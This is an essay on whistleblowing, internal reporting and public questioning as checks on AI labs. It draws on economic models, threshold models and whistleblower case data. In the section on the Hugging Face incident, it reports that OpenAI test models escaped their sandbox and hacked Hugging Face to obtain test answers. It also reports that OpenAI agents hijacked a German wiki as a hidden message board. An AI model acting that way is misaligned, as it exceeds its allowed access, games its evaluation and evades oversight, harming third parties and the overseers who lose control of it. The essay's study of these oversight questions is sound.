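# Whistleblowing, insider reporting and public questioning as checks on AI labs

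## Who can see inside an AI lab, and how they can speak

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab knows far more about its models, accidents and intentions than any regulator, customer or journalist, and it publishes part of what it knows. The rest becomes public, if at all, in three ways: insiders report what they have seen, staff talk openly about their work and worries, or outsiders ask questions on the record and publish the replies, including refusals to answer. Insiders here are current and former employees, contractors, and outside testers with access to a lab's systems.

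### What counts as whistleblowing

*Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli, gives the usual definition of whistleblowing. It describes whistleblowing as "disclosure by organization members (former or current) of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that their employer controls, made to "persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". The whistleblower also lacks the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels a dangerous project is not a whistleblower.

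The practice need not be illegal, which matters a good deal for AI. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from an advocacy group that supports AI insiders, point out that nobody can report a breach of law where no law exists. The complaint must then rest on the practice being "illegitimate", the hardest word in the definition. Near and Miceli follow the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a practice is legitimate if members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to engage in it. An engineer who says she thinks her lab releases models too fast is dissenting from a decision the company is entitled to make, while one who reveals that the lab skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run is blowing the whistle. Many of safety researchers' complaints fall between these cases, and honest people can disagree about which of them count as whistleblowing.

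Scholars also disagree about whether whistleblowing includes complaints made inside an organisation. Some early writers counted only disclosures to outsiders. Near and Miceli included internal complaints because nobody had yet studied whether the two differ. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses the separate term "internal reporting" for concerns raised within the organisation. The wider definition suits the AI cases better, because insiders often take the same concern to a manager, then to the board, then to a newspaper.

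Leaking overlaps with whistleblowing. In the Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project*, Alex Veeneman describes how the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, distinguishes the two. A leaker is an anonymous source who passes on unauthorised information about an organisation's inner workings, while a whistleblower releases information that shows serious wrongdoing, waste or abuse of trust. Mark Felt, the FBI official who secretly helped the Washington Post with Watergate, fits both descriptions. Dana Gold of the same group argues that the word "leaker" strips a source of moral standing and may frighten off others. Employers have an obvious interest in the word "leaker" and sources in "whistleblower", so it is worth establishing what the person disclosed before using either.

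A resignation in protest becomes whistleblowing when the person who leaves also discloses the practice they resigned over. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. Outsiders learn very little from a resignation alone except that somebody was unhappy.

### The routes, from nearest to farthest

| Route | Who learns of the concern | Who can identify the speaker |
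|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager, and anyone the manager tells | The manager, and often the whole team |
| Internal channel (hotline, compliance officer) | The staff who run it | Those staff, unless it takes anonymous reports |
| Board or board committee | Directors, who can overrule executives | Directors, and whoever prepares their papers |
| Third-party evaluator | An outside body that the lab has let in | The evaluator, and the lab if it logs the contact |
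| Regulator, attorney general or legislator | Officials, some with power to demand documents | The officials; the lab may guess |
| Journalist | The journalist, then the public | The journalist and perhaps an editor; the lab may guess |
| Open statement | Everybody at once | Everybody, if the speaker signs it |

Most people start near the top of the table. More than 95 percent of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem internally, according to the Society of Professional Journalists. Telling a manager takes no preparation, but it offers no anonymity, and the manager may be the person whose decision is in question. Near and Miceli noted that even this mild step can unsettle an organisation, because it shows that someone has noticed the practice and wants it to end.

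Anonymity in an internal channel depends partly on how many people had the information. If four people saw a test result, an unsigned report about it has four possible authors. Ganz and Koch therefore want, in addition to a promise of confidentiality, a channel that is independent of executives and the legal department, preferably under the board, and that gives monthly updates to the person who reported. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a standing team that checks the company's risk management and answers directly to the board. Whistleblowers could go to that team, though Schuett concedes that senior management can capture it.

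Third-party evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, are outside the company, see only what it lets them see, and cannot order it to do anything. An employee who answers an evaluator's questions as part of the job is using a sanctioned route, but one who writes to the evaluator privately is using an informal channel. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around 1 October 2026 hinges on where sanctioned contact ends and informal contact begins, and the company and the researchers describe the case very differently.

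Government officials can compel a lab to hand over documents. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI at about the same time, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. An insider's report can tell officials which documents to ask for, but someone in the office must be able to understand them. Ganz and Koch list technical expertise among the things a receiving agency needs. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, says that California law generally protects disclosures to government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. If he is right, an insider takes a greater legal risk by telling a third-party evaluator, even one who works in the lab's offices, than by telling the attorney general.

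An insider who talks to a journalist can reach a wide audience without being named, but the account is less credible because readers cannot judge an anonymous source. If the insider signs a public statement instead, both readers and the employer can weigh the insider's position and record. How dangerous this is for the insider depends on whether the lab has an open communication norm, meaning a shared expectation that staff may state their views and concerns in public without penalty. Where this norm holds, a public statement may not be an act of rebellion.

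### What insiders can see and outsiders cannot

Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but if a lab keeps a model for itself, they see only the results the lab chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives a rough measure of this gap, using a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 47 percent for the risks of their models, 31 percent for what they do about those risks, and 15 percent for the effects of the models once in use. The scores are two years old and rest on reports that the developers themselves submitted, so they don't measure how much any lab discloses today.

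Published test results also have gaps. Bommasani and colleagues want to know how long outside testers had with a model, how much access they had, who paid them and whether a contract limits what they can reveal. They also note that outsiders cannot tell whether leading developers have several of the measures that would keep a model from being stolen, including access controls and the detection of disloyal staff. Employees on the relevant teams know these things.

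Staff also know where the research is heading, because they see which projects get people and computing power long before any paper appears. Some will know what the company asks of legislators in private, which may differ from what it says about regulation in public. Lobbying filings show outsiders how much the company spent and on which subjects, but not what it told legislators.

A lab's practice can also differ from its stated plan, which is its own account of what it intends to build, when, and under what safeguards. Outsiders can check a plan only against conduct they can observe. Koch (2026), a critic, gives an example in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability", meaning a race towards systems whose workings nobody can follow. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6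 Astra, which its own white paper describes as harder to monitor. Anyone could spot that mismatch because both the statement and the white paper were public. If a lab quietly drops a test or overrules its safety team, only insiders can notice.

Employees can still be wrong. An employee sees only one team's part of the work and may think others have ignored a question that they have already settled. Near and Miceli acknowledged that the two sides in a dispute may simply have different information.

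### The Hugging Face incident: who spoke, and when

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models were trying to get the answers to the test.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a few days after the break-in, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI notified Hugging Face ten days after the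 attack.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI knew in the meantime. OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July post that its own security team had discovered the activity, but gave no date. Reuters' sources said the company did not know about it until Hugging Face published, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that when other AI executives demanded details, OpenAI promised a technical report without saying when it would appear. The report came out on 26 August, alongside findings from outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed things the company had still not disclosed.

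OpenAI's own accounts revealed that one of the models was an internal research prototype the company never intended to release, so the public might never have heard of it without the break-in. They also revealed an earlier warning that no outsider could have seen. Agent activity had caused an outage of an internal system, and OpenAI's security researchers investigated, patched the fault and let the tests resume, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times*.

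Outsiders also exposed the next case. On 4 September, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, four AI safety researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki from May onwards and used it as a message board. Reuters reported the evidence the same day, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of it. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reports that OpenAI officials found out "weeks ago", while Nolan, writing a month later, put it at months. The researchers suspect it was in June, when internet addresses linked to OpenAI visited the site. OpenAI explained that it had regarded the episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already described in safety reports, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such things. It promised its own disclosure framework.

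Reuters also reported that some OpenAI employees had wanted to look closely at the wiki incident but met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* includes both the claim and the denial, and readers have no way to tell which is true. The researchers were in a stronger position because their evidence was on a public website. But they had only what the agents had posted, and they wrote that the models' recorded reasoning, which OpenAI would hold, would probably reveal much more about motive.

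For September, Koch lists further incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. Around 1 October, OpenAI itself announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to agent activity of this kind. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

### How labs employ their staff

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, and American employment is usually at-will. Either side can end it at any time without giving a reason, but an employer can't fire someone for a reason the law forbids, such as discrimination. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where an employer generally needs a fair reason to dismiss someone who has served a qualifying period.

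A large part of lab employees' pay is equity, meaning shares or share-like units earned over several years. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it, or roughly $245,000 to $320,000, in equity. Google DeepMind's staff can sell their shares on the market because its parent company is listed. Staff at a private company usually have to wait for a stock market listing or a tender offer, which is a sale organised by the company. Until then, a good part of their savings may depend on the company's success and goodwill.

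Few companies build systems of this kind, and people move between them, so a reputation as a troublemaker at one can reach the others. Many of the staff are not US citizens, and those whose employer sponsors their visa have only a short time after dismissal to find another sponsor or leave the country. Ganz and Koch add that this makes it harder to stay and pursue a retaliation claim in court. A manager who dismisses such an employee can therefore take away their salary, unvested equity and right to live in the country long before anyone has established whether the disclosure was justified.

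The money can also make it easier to speak out. An employee who has already sold several years of equity, and whose skills rival labs want, may be freer to speak than almost any other, though much depends on the agreements they signed.

### Three tests

The same three tests apply to tools as different as hotlines, statutes and questions at a press conference: whether the tool brings out true information, whether that information changes anyone's conduct, and who bears the burden. Hugging Face's post of 16 July does well on the first test, since it was right about the AI agent and open about not knowing whose it was. The second test is harder to pass. The wiki disclosure led OpenAI to promise a reporting framework, which is not yet a change in conduct. On the third test, Hugging Face did the clean-up, the four researchers gave their time, and any employee who talked to Reuters risked losing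 their job.

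## Models of when an insider speaks or stays silent

An engineer who learns that her lab skipped a safety test can complain, leave or keep working. Economists and sociologists have modelled such choices since the 1970s, mostly to study fraud, strikes and riots. Their models fit AI labs imperfectly, because people agree less about what counts as wrongdoing at an AI lab than they do in a fraud case.

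### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about how organisations find out that they are getting worse. Managers learn more when people complain (voice) than when they leave (exit). But complaining takes effort, and people rarely do it unless they think it could change something.

Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, although they would also have complained the loudest. His example was the Nigerian railway. Shippers who could not stand its service switched to lorries, the state covered the losses, and the managers kept the customers who tolerated poor service. If an AI lab's most worried researchers resign, internal complaints could likewise fall without the lab becoming any safer.

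Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that keeps members in an organization longer than they would stay if they decided by calculation alone. It gives their complaints time to work, particularly when managers know they could leave. But loyal people can also talk themselves into staying too long. Hirschman's example was the officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who privately opposed the Vietnam War and did not resign. Each could believe that policy would be worse without him, while his colleagues came to treat him as the house dissenter, whose objections they could predict and therefore discount. A safety researcher who stays at a lab to keep influence over its decisions similarly risks staying too long and having their objections discounted.

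Some organisations continue to affect people who leave them. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated at the public school, and a researcher who quits an AI lab still lives in a world with its models. Hirschman argued that the real choice in such cases is between voice from inside and voice from outside after leaving.

### What a report costs the person who makes it

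Speaking up has the public-good problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone shares the benefit of a report, but one person bears the burden of making it. Suppose a disclosure prevents $1 billion of damage that would have fallen evenly on 340 million Americans. Each of them, including the insider, gains about $3, so none of the others has a financial reason to contribute more than that to her legal bills.

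In the volunteer's dilemma, a simple model from game theory, a danger is less likely to be reported when more insiders know of it, even though only one of them has to speak. Suppose that several insiders know of the same danger, that each wants somebody to report it, and that reporting would harm each of them half as much as the fix would benefit her. Each would rather leave it to a colleague. If they can't coordinate and all reason alike, the chance that nobody reports the danger is 25 percent with two insiders and 46 percent with ten.

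A hypothetical employee earns $0.4 million a year and holds $4 million of equity. If she speaks, she has a 30 percent chance of facing retaliation, which would cost her a year's salary and all of the equity. Her expected loss from speaking is 0.3 × ($0.4 million + $4 million), or $1.32 million.

Now suppose the law entitles her to double back pay and she would win her case half the time. A win brings $0.8 million, so the law is worth $0.4 million to her on average if the company retaliates. The company retaliates 30 percent of the time, so the law reduces her expected loss by only $0.12 million. If the court also restores her equity when she wins, the loss falls much further.

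| Legal protection (illustrative figures) | Recovered if she wins | Expected loss from speaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $1.32 million |
| Double back pay, won half the time | $0.8 million | $1.20 million |
| Double back pay and restored equity, won half the time | $4.8 million | $0.60 million |

Double back pay does very little to reduce her expected loss. Even if she were certain to win, she would expect to lose $1.08 million, because her equity is worth ten years of salary. Someone with that much equity would have joined before the company's value rose. For a newer colleague with the same salary and $0.5 million of equity, the law cuts the expected loss by almost half, from $0.27 million to $0.15 million. So a remedy that covers only wages protects recent recruits far better than it protects early employees, who may well know more.

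Whether she speaks also depends on what she thinks the report will achieve. She speaks if

(chance that the report works × what the fix is worth to her) + relief to her conscience > expected loss.

Suppose she would give up $3 million to see the danger fixed, which makes her unusually public-spirited. If she thinks the report has a 10 percent chance of success, it is worth $0.3 million to her, much less than the $1.32 million it would cost her. If she thinks the chance is 50 percent, the report is worth $1.5 million, and she speaks even if staying silent wouldn't trouble her conscience. On these figures, a regulator known for acting on reports adds ten times as much to her incentive to speak as the double-back-pay law does.

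Money is clearly not the only factor. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found an apparently moral motive in nearly all of their cases, along with widespread doubt that anyone would act. Loyalty to colleagues and fear of risk also discourage reporting. An insider may well fear a 30 percent chance of losing most of what she owns more than a certain loss of $1.32 million. The sum also excludes harm to her later career. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, mention ostracism and poorer job prospects. They add that employers may turn down applicants who seem likely to report, even if those applicants never have. In an industry with so few companies, a record of public worry about safety could be enough to deter an employer from hiring someone.

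### Choosing whom to tell

The calculation treats a report as a single act, but an insider also has to choose whom to tell. Most still try their employer first, even when a reward scheme does not require it (Iwasaki 2025). For example, a Pfizer employee discovered that the drug company was illegally marketing a medicine, Bextra, for uses that the US Food and Drug Administration had declined to approve because of safety concerns. He complained internally, but the marketing continued. He then sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens bring fraud cases on the government's behalf. Federal and state investigations followed, and Pfizer eventually settled.

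Economists disagree about internal reporting, largely because they make different assumptions about who receives the report. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* summarises a model in which the compliance department is honest and independent. The employee suffers if the crime goes ahead, even though she loses no money, so she has a reason to want it stopped. If she reports internally, the department takes preventive measures that discourage further misconduct.

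Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) conclude in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that reward schemes should not require people to report internally first. They consider a firm whose top managers are involved in the wrongdoing. An internal report warns these managers, who can then offer the employee some benefit to keep quiet (a "bribe" in the model), so that the information never reaches law enforcement.

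Each model seems right about a different kind of complaint. If one team at a lab botched its tests, the executives probably want to know, so it is fair to assume an honest department. A decision to release a model early usually comes from the top, and the model by Buccirossi and his co-authors fits complaints about it better. The bribe could be as ordinary as a promotion or a new equity grant. The employee who accepts it may sincerely believe that the company has listened, in which case she has become Hirschman's house dissenter.

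### How acting on a report can expose its source

A regulator that acts on reports makes them more worthwhile, as the $3 million example showed, but its action may also reveal who made the report. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem as a game between a regulator, a manager who may misbehave, and an employee who sees what the manager does. The manager cannot read the employee's messages to the regulator, but he can see whether the regulator intervenes and can threaten in advance to punish the employee if it does.

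In this model, a regulator who responds too closely to reports discourages employees from making them. If the regulator intervenes only after a report, any intervention shows the manager that the employee talked. An employee who fears the manager's threats therefore stays silent, and the manager never has to carry them out. The regulator receives no complaints and may take that as a sign that all is well.

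A regulator can make it harder for managers to infer that somebody reported them by inspecting some sites without reports and not inspecting every site with one. If 50 of 1,000 sites produce a report, and the regulator inspects 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the other 950, it makes 30 inspections at sites with reports and 95 at sites without. A manager whose site is inspected can then infer a 24 percent probability that somebody reported him. If the regulator inspected only sites with reports, that probability would be 100 percent.

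The manager could still punish the employee after every inspection, but about three-quarters of the time he would be punishing someone who had kept quiet, and losing staff he might prefer to keep. The threat also deters less, because even a silent employee now faces a 10 percent risk of inspection and punishment. Reporting raises that risk to 60 percent, so it adds 50 percentage points instead of 100. If the manager always carries out his threat, the hypothetical employee with $4.4 million at stake expects to lose an extra $2.2 million by speaking, instead of $4.4 million.

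To provide this cover, the regulator leaves 20 of the 50 reports without an inspection and carries out 95 inspections at sites that nobody complained about. That may be worthwhile for ordinary breaches, but it hardly works for an urgent warning, since no official would want to explain that a credible report of a dangerous model was among the 40 percent randomly left without an inspection. The regulator could instead inspect every site with a report and 20 percent of the rest. Only 21 percent of inspections would then follow a report, much as before, but the total would rise to 240, and speaking would add 80 percentage points to the employee's risk instead of 50.

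There are also far fewer than 1,000 leading AI labs, so a regulator would have to spread its random checks over teams, models and documents, for instance by requesting the records of thirty tests when the report concerned one. Otherwise the subject of the request would reveal the source.

Employers can use the same method in staff surveys. Chassang and Zehnder, in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, compare two ways of giving respondents deniability. In a typical randomised-response survey, each employee privately tosses a coin and answers "yes" on heads, whatever the truth, so a "yes" does not reveal the true answer. Their theory predicts that this fails because nobody else sees the coin, so a frightened employee can ignore it and answer "no". The alternative, hard garbling, changes some answers after employees have given them.

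If the software records one in five "no" answers as "yes", and 28 percent of recorded answers are "yes", the true share is 10 percent, because 10 percent plus a fifth of the remaining 90 percent makes 28. The employer learns how common the problem is but cannot tell who reported it, because only about 36 percent of the people with a recorded "yes" gave that answer and the rest answered "no". Staff still have to trust that the software works as described and that nobody keeps the original answers.

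### Why a hundred people can stay silent together

An insider can also reduce her risk by speaking alongside others. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) provides the standard model of this. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining them outweigh the drawbacks for her. Granovetter mostly wrote about riots, but he also applied the idea to strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is dangerous. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. Lab employees on sponsored visas presumably have higher thresholds too.

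Granovetter's best-known example also works with a protest letter. Of 100 employees, one will sign even if nobody else does, so her threshold is 0. Another will sign once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to a threshold of 99. The first signature leads to the second, those two lead to the third, and soon all 100 have signed. But if the employee whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, only the first person signs, because everybody else is waiting for at least two signatures.

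The two workforces are almost identical, yet a newspaper would report a staff revolt in the first case and a single disgruntled employee in the second. Granovetter warns that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Managers make this mistake when they take silence for contentment, as do outsiders who assume that everyone on a long list of signatures felt strongly.

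Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried more realistic groups of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Under his equation, about four people end up joining if the standard deviation is 12, but practically everybody joins if it is 13. Nobody could measure employees' thresholds precisely enough to tell the two cases apart in advance.

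A dismissal can have a similar effect. If the company fires somebody for speaking out and this raises each employee's threshold by one, the thresholds that ran from 0 to 99 now run from 1 to 100. Nobody is willing to sign first, so the number of signatures drops from 100 to zero, although each person is only slightly more afraid than before. This is an extreme case of a chilling effect, in which people who were not punished themselves stay silent because they fear punishment.

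In the meantime, people in this position often express opinions they do not hold. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Each person weighs the strain of pretending against the penalty for honesty, which depends on how many others are honest. An employee who nods along in meetings therefore misleads her colleagues as well as her managers. Her colleagues think she is content and become more cautious, and she makes the same mistake about them. If someone then speaks honestly, opinion can seem to change within days, although private opinion had changed long before. Kuran used the idea to explain why the Iranian revolution and the fall of communism in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

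A strong shared wish to speak doesn't guarantee that anyone will, either. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which no one ever acts, though they all badly want to, because each member needs one other person to go first. Everybody joins in Granovetter's first group, even though its average threshold of 49.5 suggests much weaker interest.

Macy and Evtushenko also think the original model exaggerates how easily one missing person can stop a cascade. In Granovetter's version, people always act once their threshold is met and never before. Real people sometimes lose patience, misjudge the mood or have a bad day, so Macy and Evtushenko replace the strict rule with a probability of joining, 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage who have already joined and m is a number that shrinks as behaviour becomes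 more erratic. They also let people drop out after joining.

In the stalled letter, one person has signed and the next two employees have thresholds of 2. If m is 0.2, one of the values the paper uses, the formula gives each of them a 45 percent probability of signing at every step, so the letter is unlikely to stay stuck for long. In the paper's simulations, a little individual randomness removed most of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found. It could even start a cascade in a group with too few willing initiators.

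How much this reassures an insider depends on how risky it is to sign hastily. Unlike someone who joins a riot on impulse and can then go home, an engineer who signs a letter on impulse may not be able to take it back. This is a reason to expect lab staff to behave more like the strict version of the model. Staff may also not see each other's choices if the company discourages discussion, and employees in Granovetter's model can only respond to signatures they know about.

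A conditional pledge partly solves this problem. An organiser collects signatures and publishes them only if enough people sign, so nobody has to go first, but everyone has to trust the organiser with the list. In the example of 100 employees with the missing threshold of 1, suppose the organiser promises to publish nothing below 50 names. Anyone who signs will then appear with at least 49 others, so everyone with a threshold of 49 or lower can safely sign. That makes exactly 50 people, so the organiser publishes the letter, and the remaining 50 join one after another.

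### Would easier reporting bring false reports?

Whatever makes reporting easier for honest insiders also makes it easier for mistaken and vindictive ones. Buccirossi and colleagues say that opponents of rewards for whistleblowers always raise this point, and they cite a 2014 Bank of England note as an example.

The worry is reasonable where investigators are scarce. Suppose an office can investigate 20 reports a year. While reporting is risky, it receives five reports, four of them about serious problems, and it finds all four. When reporting becomes easy, it receives 50, of which nine are serious. If it can't tell which are serious and picks 20 at random, it finds 3.6 serious problems on average, fewer than before, even though insiders reported more than twice as many. If a competent first reading lets it discard 20 of the 41 other reports before picking, it finds six on average. In this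 invented example, easier reporting helps only if the first reading screens out enough of the reports that aren't serious.

In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) find that authorities should not generally pursue every complaint or impose the maximum penalty, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing. The best policy depends on why people report, which regulators rarely know. For example, an employee who wants to hurt her boss has more reason to report if the penalty is harsh, however small the offence. One who cares about the public good may keep quiet about a minor breach if the penalty would ruin a useful company, while one who only wants a clear conscience may report whatever the penalty.

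Buccirossi and colleagues reply that the law already has tools against lying, such as penalties for perjury and defamation, and that governments should strengthen those before giving up on rewards. They add that fraudulent reports do not seem to have been a major problem in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, takes tips under penalty of perjury. It pays 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions, and only when a tip leads to enforcement with sanctions above $1 million, so a liar would have to fool the investigators before being paid.

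In their model, the reward and the penalty for knowingly false reports have to stay in balance, so a scheme with large rewards needs severe penalties. Where employers retaliate, there is also a minimum reward below which nobody reports. If the employee in the earlier example faces an expected loss of $1.32 million and has a 20 percent chance of earning a reward, money alone will persuade her to report only if the reward exceeds $6.6 million. Modest fines would not produce a reward that large. If the reward is 30 percent of the sanctions, the company would have to pay more than $22 million, and if it is 10 percent, more than $66 million.

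Givati (2016), in *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, finds that the best reward does not always rise with how much the whistleblower stands to lose. This is plausibly because a larger reward at first makes up for a larger loss, but beyond some point a reward large enough to tempt honest insiders would tempt too many dishonest ones. According to Buccirossi and colleagues, Givati also shows that rewarding whistleblowers works better than employing more police when the risk of false reports is small enough.

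Buccirossi and colleagues find that if courts demand too much proof, employees never report and the firm always breaks the law. If courts demand too little, employees report whether or not the firm is guilty, so good behaviour no longer protects the firm and it breaks the law in this case too. Only making courts more accurate, so that they make fewer mistakes in both directions, helps without this trade-off.

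On this model, rewards work badly where judges make many mistakes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to pay for reports about AI risk. A court can establish whether a company inflated its accounts. It would find it much harder to decide whether a lab released a model with too little testing, particularly if no rule sets out how much is enough, so judges would make many mistakes about such claims. Rewards should work better for narrow factual matters, such as whether a lab ran a test it had told a regulator it would run. Penalties for lying do not prevent honest errors.

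Officials might also guard against false reports by waiting for a second accuser. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows how this can backfire when the punishment is severe. An offender with a lot to lose avoids wronging several people at once. His victim can infer that others probably have nothing to report, so she expects to be the only accuser and to risk retaliation without getting him punished. Genuine victims therefore hold back, and an accusation may then reflect a private grudge as easily as a real offence. In the extreme case, accusations carry almost no information and offences become common.

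Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, reach the same result for courts that pool several accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offence. A manager at a lab could exploit this by keeping each problem inside a different team, so that no two employees saw the same thing. One remedy in the 2019 paper is a milder punishment, which gives the offender less reason to be so careful and his victims more reason to expect that others will accuse him too.

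## Field data and experiments from other industries

The models of when insiders speak need data on how often employers retaliate, whether money changes anyone's decision, and how many reports turn out to be false. AI labs are too new to provide this data, but researchers have measured whistleblowing in drug marketing, accounting, nuclear power and government, and in laboratory experiments with volunteers.

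### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker wanted to advise governments on a whistleblower office for the AI industry, which would take tips, investigate them, and pay or protect the people who sent them. They drew 30 cases at random from the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries from 1978 to 2020, and nearly three-quarters are American. Beri spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, mostly reading interviews and news reports, and recorded 58 facts about it.

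The typical person in the sample was 44, well educated, and a mid-level employee or executive in an organisation with more than 10,000 staff. Fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing (23 percent), followed by safety violations (20 percent). At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of finding out.

| What moved or deterred them (number of cases) | Present | Absent | Unclear |
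|---|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| A grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Fear of losing social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |

Beri and Baker classified no case as lacking a moral motive. They tried to correct for flattering self-descriptions by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, although all of them had filed lawsuits that could pay them a share of the proceeds. But moral motives can't explain why the whistleblowers spoke and their colleagues didn't if the colleagues had them too, as they may have. More surprisingly, at least a third of the celebrated whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases also seem to have had a grudge,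 though this did not make them wrong about the facts.

Half of the 30 made their first report inside the organisation and half outside it. By the last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside. The Society of Professional Journalists says 95 percent of whistleblowers try internally first. The share here is much lower, probably because these are famous cases, and employees whose managers fix the problem don't end up on lists of notable whistleblowers.

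Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of cases. Unclear cases count as a no in the low figure and as a yes in the high one. Between 20 and 30 percent of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half and helped those of 17 to 30 percent, although one of the people it helped, Erin Brockovich, never worked for the company she exposed.

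Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four were anonymous at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner were later identified. This is very weak evidence of how well anonymity works, because whistleblowers who stay anonymous rarely become famous.

The sample also leaves out people whose reports were ignored and people who kept quiet, so it cannot show what leads people to speak up rather than stay silent. It is also small. Even if the 30 people had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, a retaliation rate of 57 percent would be compatible with a true rate of about 39 to 74 percent.

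Beri and Baker end with ten recommendations. A government should:

1. pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any fine;
2. set fines high enough to cancel the gain from breaking the law;
3. forbid retaliation;
4. offer witness protection where there are threats of violence;
5. accept anonymous tips;
6. secure the office's computers, so that identities don't leak;
7. give the office enough staff and money;
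8. publicise it, including through compulsory training;
9. build trust in it, for instance through endorsements from officials and industry leaders;
10. provide advice for people who are unsure whether they have a case.

The 30 cases support some of these measures much better than others. Retaliation was common and people feared it, which is a good reason to forbid it. Advice also looks worthwhile, because half of the 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers reported health problems caused by stress. Only four people in the sample used a procedure that could have paid them, so Beri and Baker's argument for cash rewards relies mostly on economic theory, experiments and the record of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a larger share of the fine than the SEC pays because they give up such lucrative careers.

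### Who exposes corporate fraud

A better way to find out how much insiders matter is to start from the wrongdoing and ask who uncovered it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) did this for large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They began with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004, kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped cases that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. The frauds are described as alleged because the companies nearly always settled without admitting anything.

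For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who first exposed the fraud. In about 30 percent of cases the company itself did, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152. Employees accounted for the largest share of these, at 17 percent, followed by short sellers (investors who bet on a fall in the share price) at 14.5 percent, industry regulators and the media at 13 percent each, and auditors at 10.5 percent. The SEC, whose job includes catching such frauds, exposed 7 percent.

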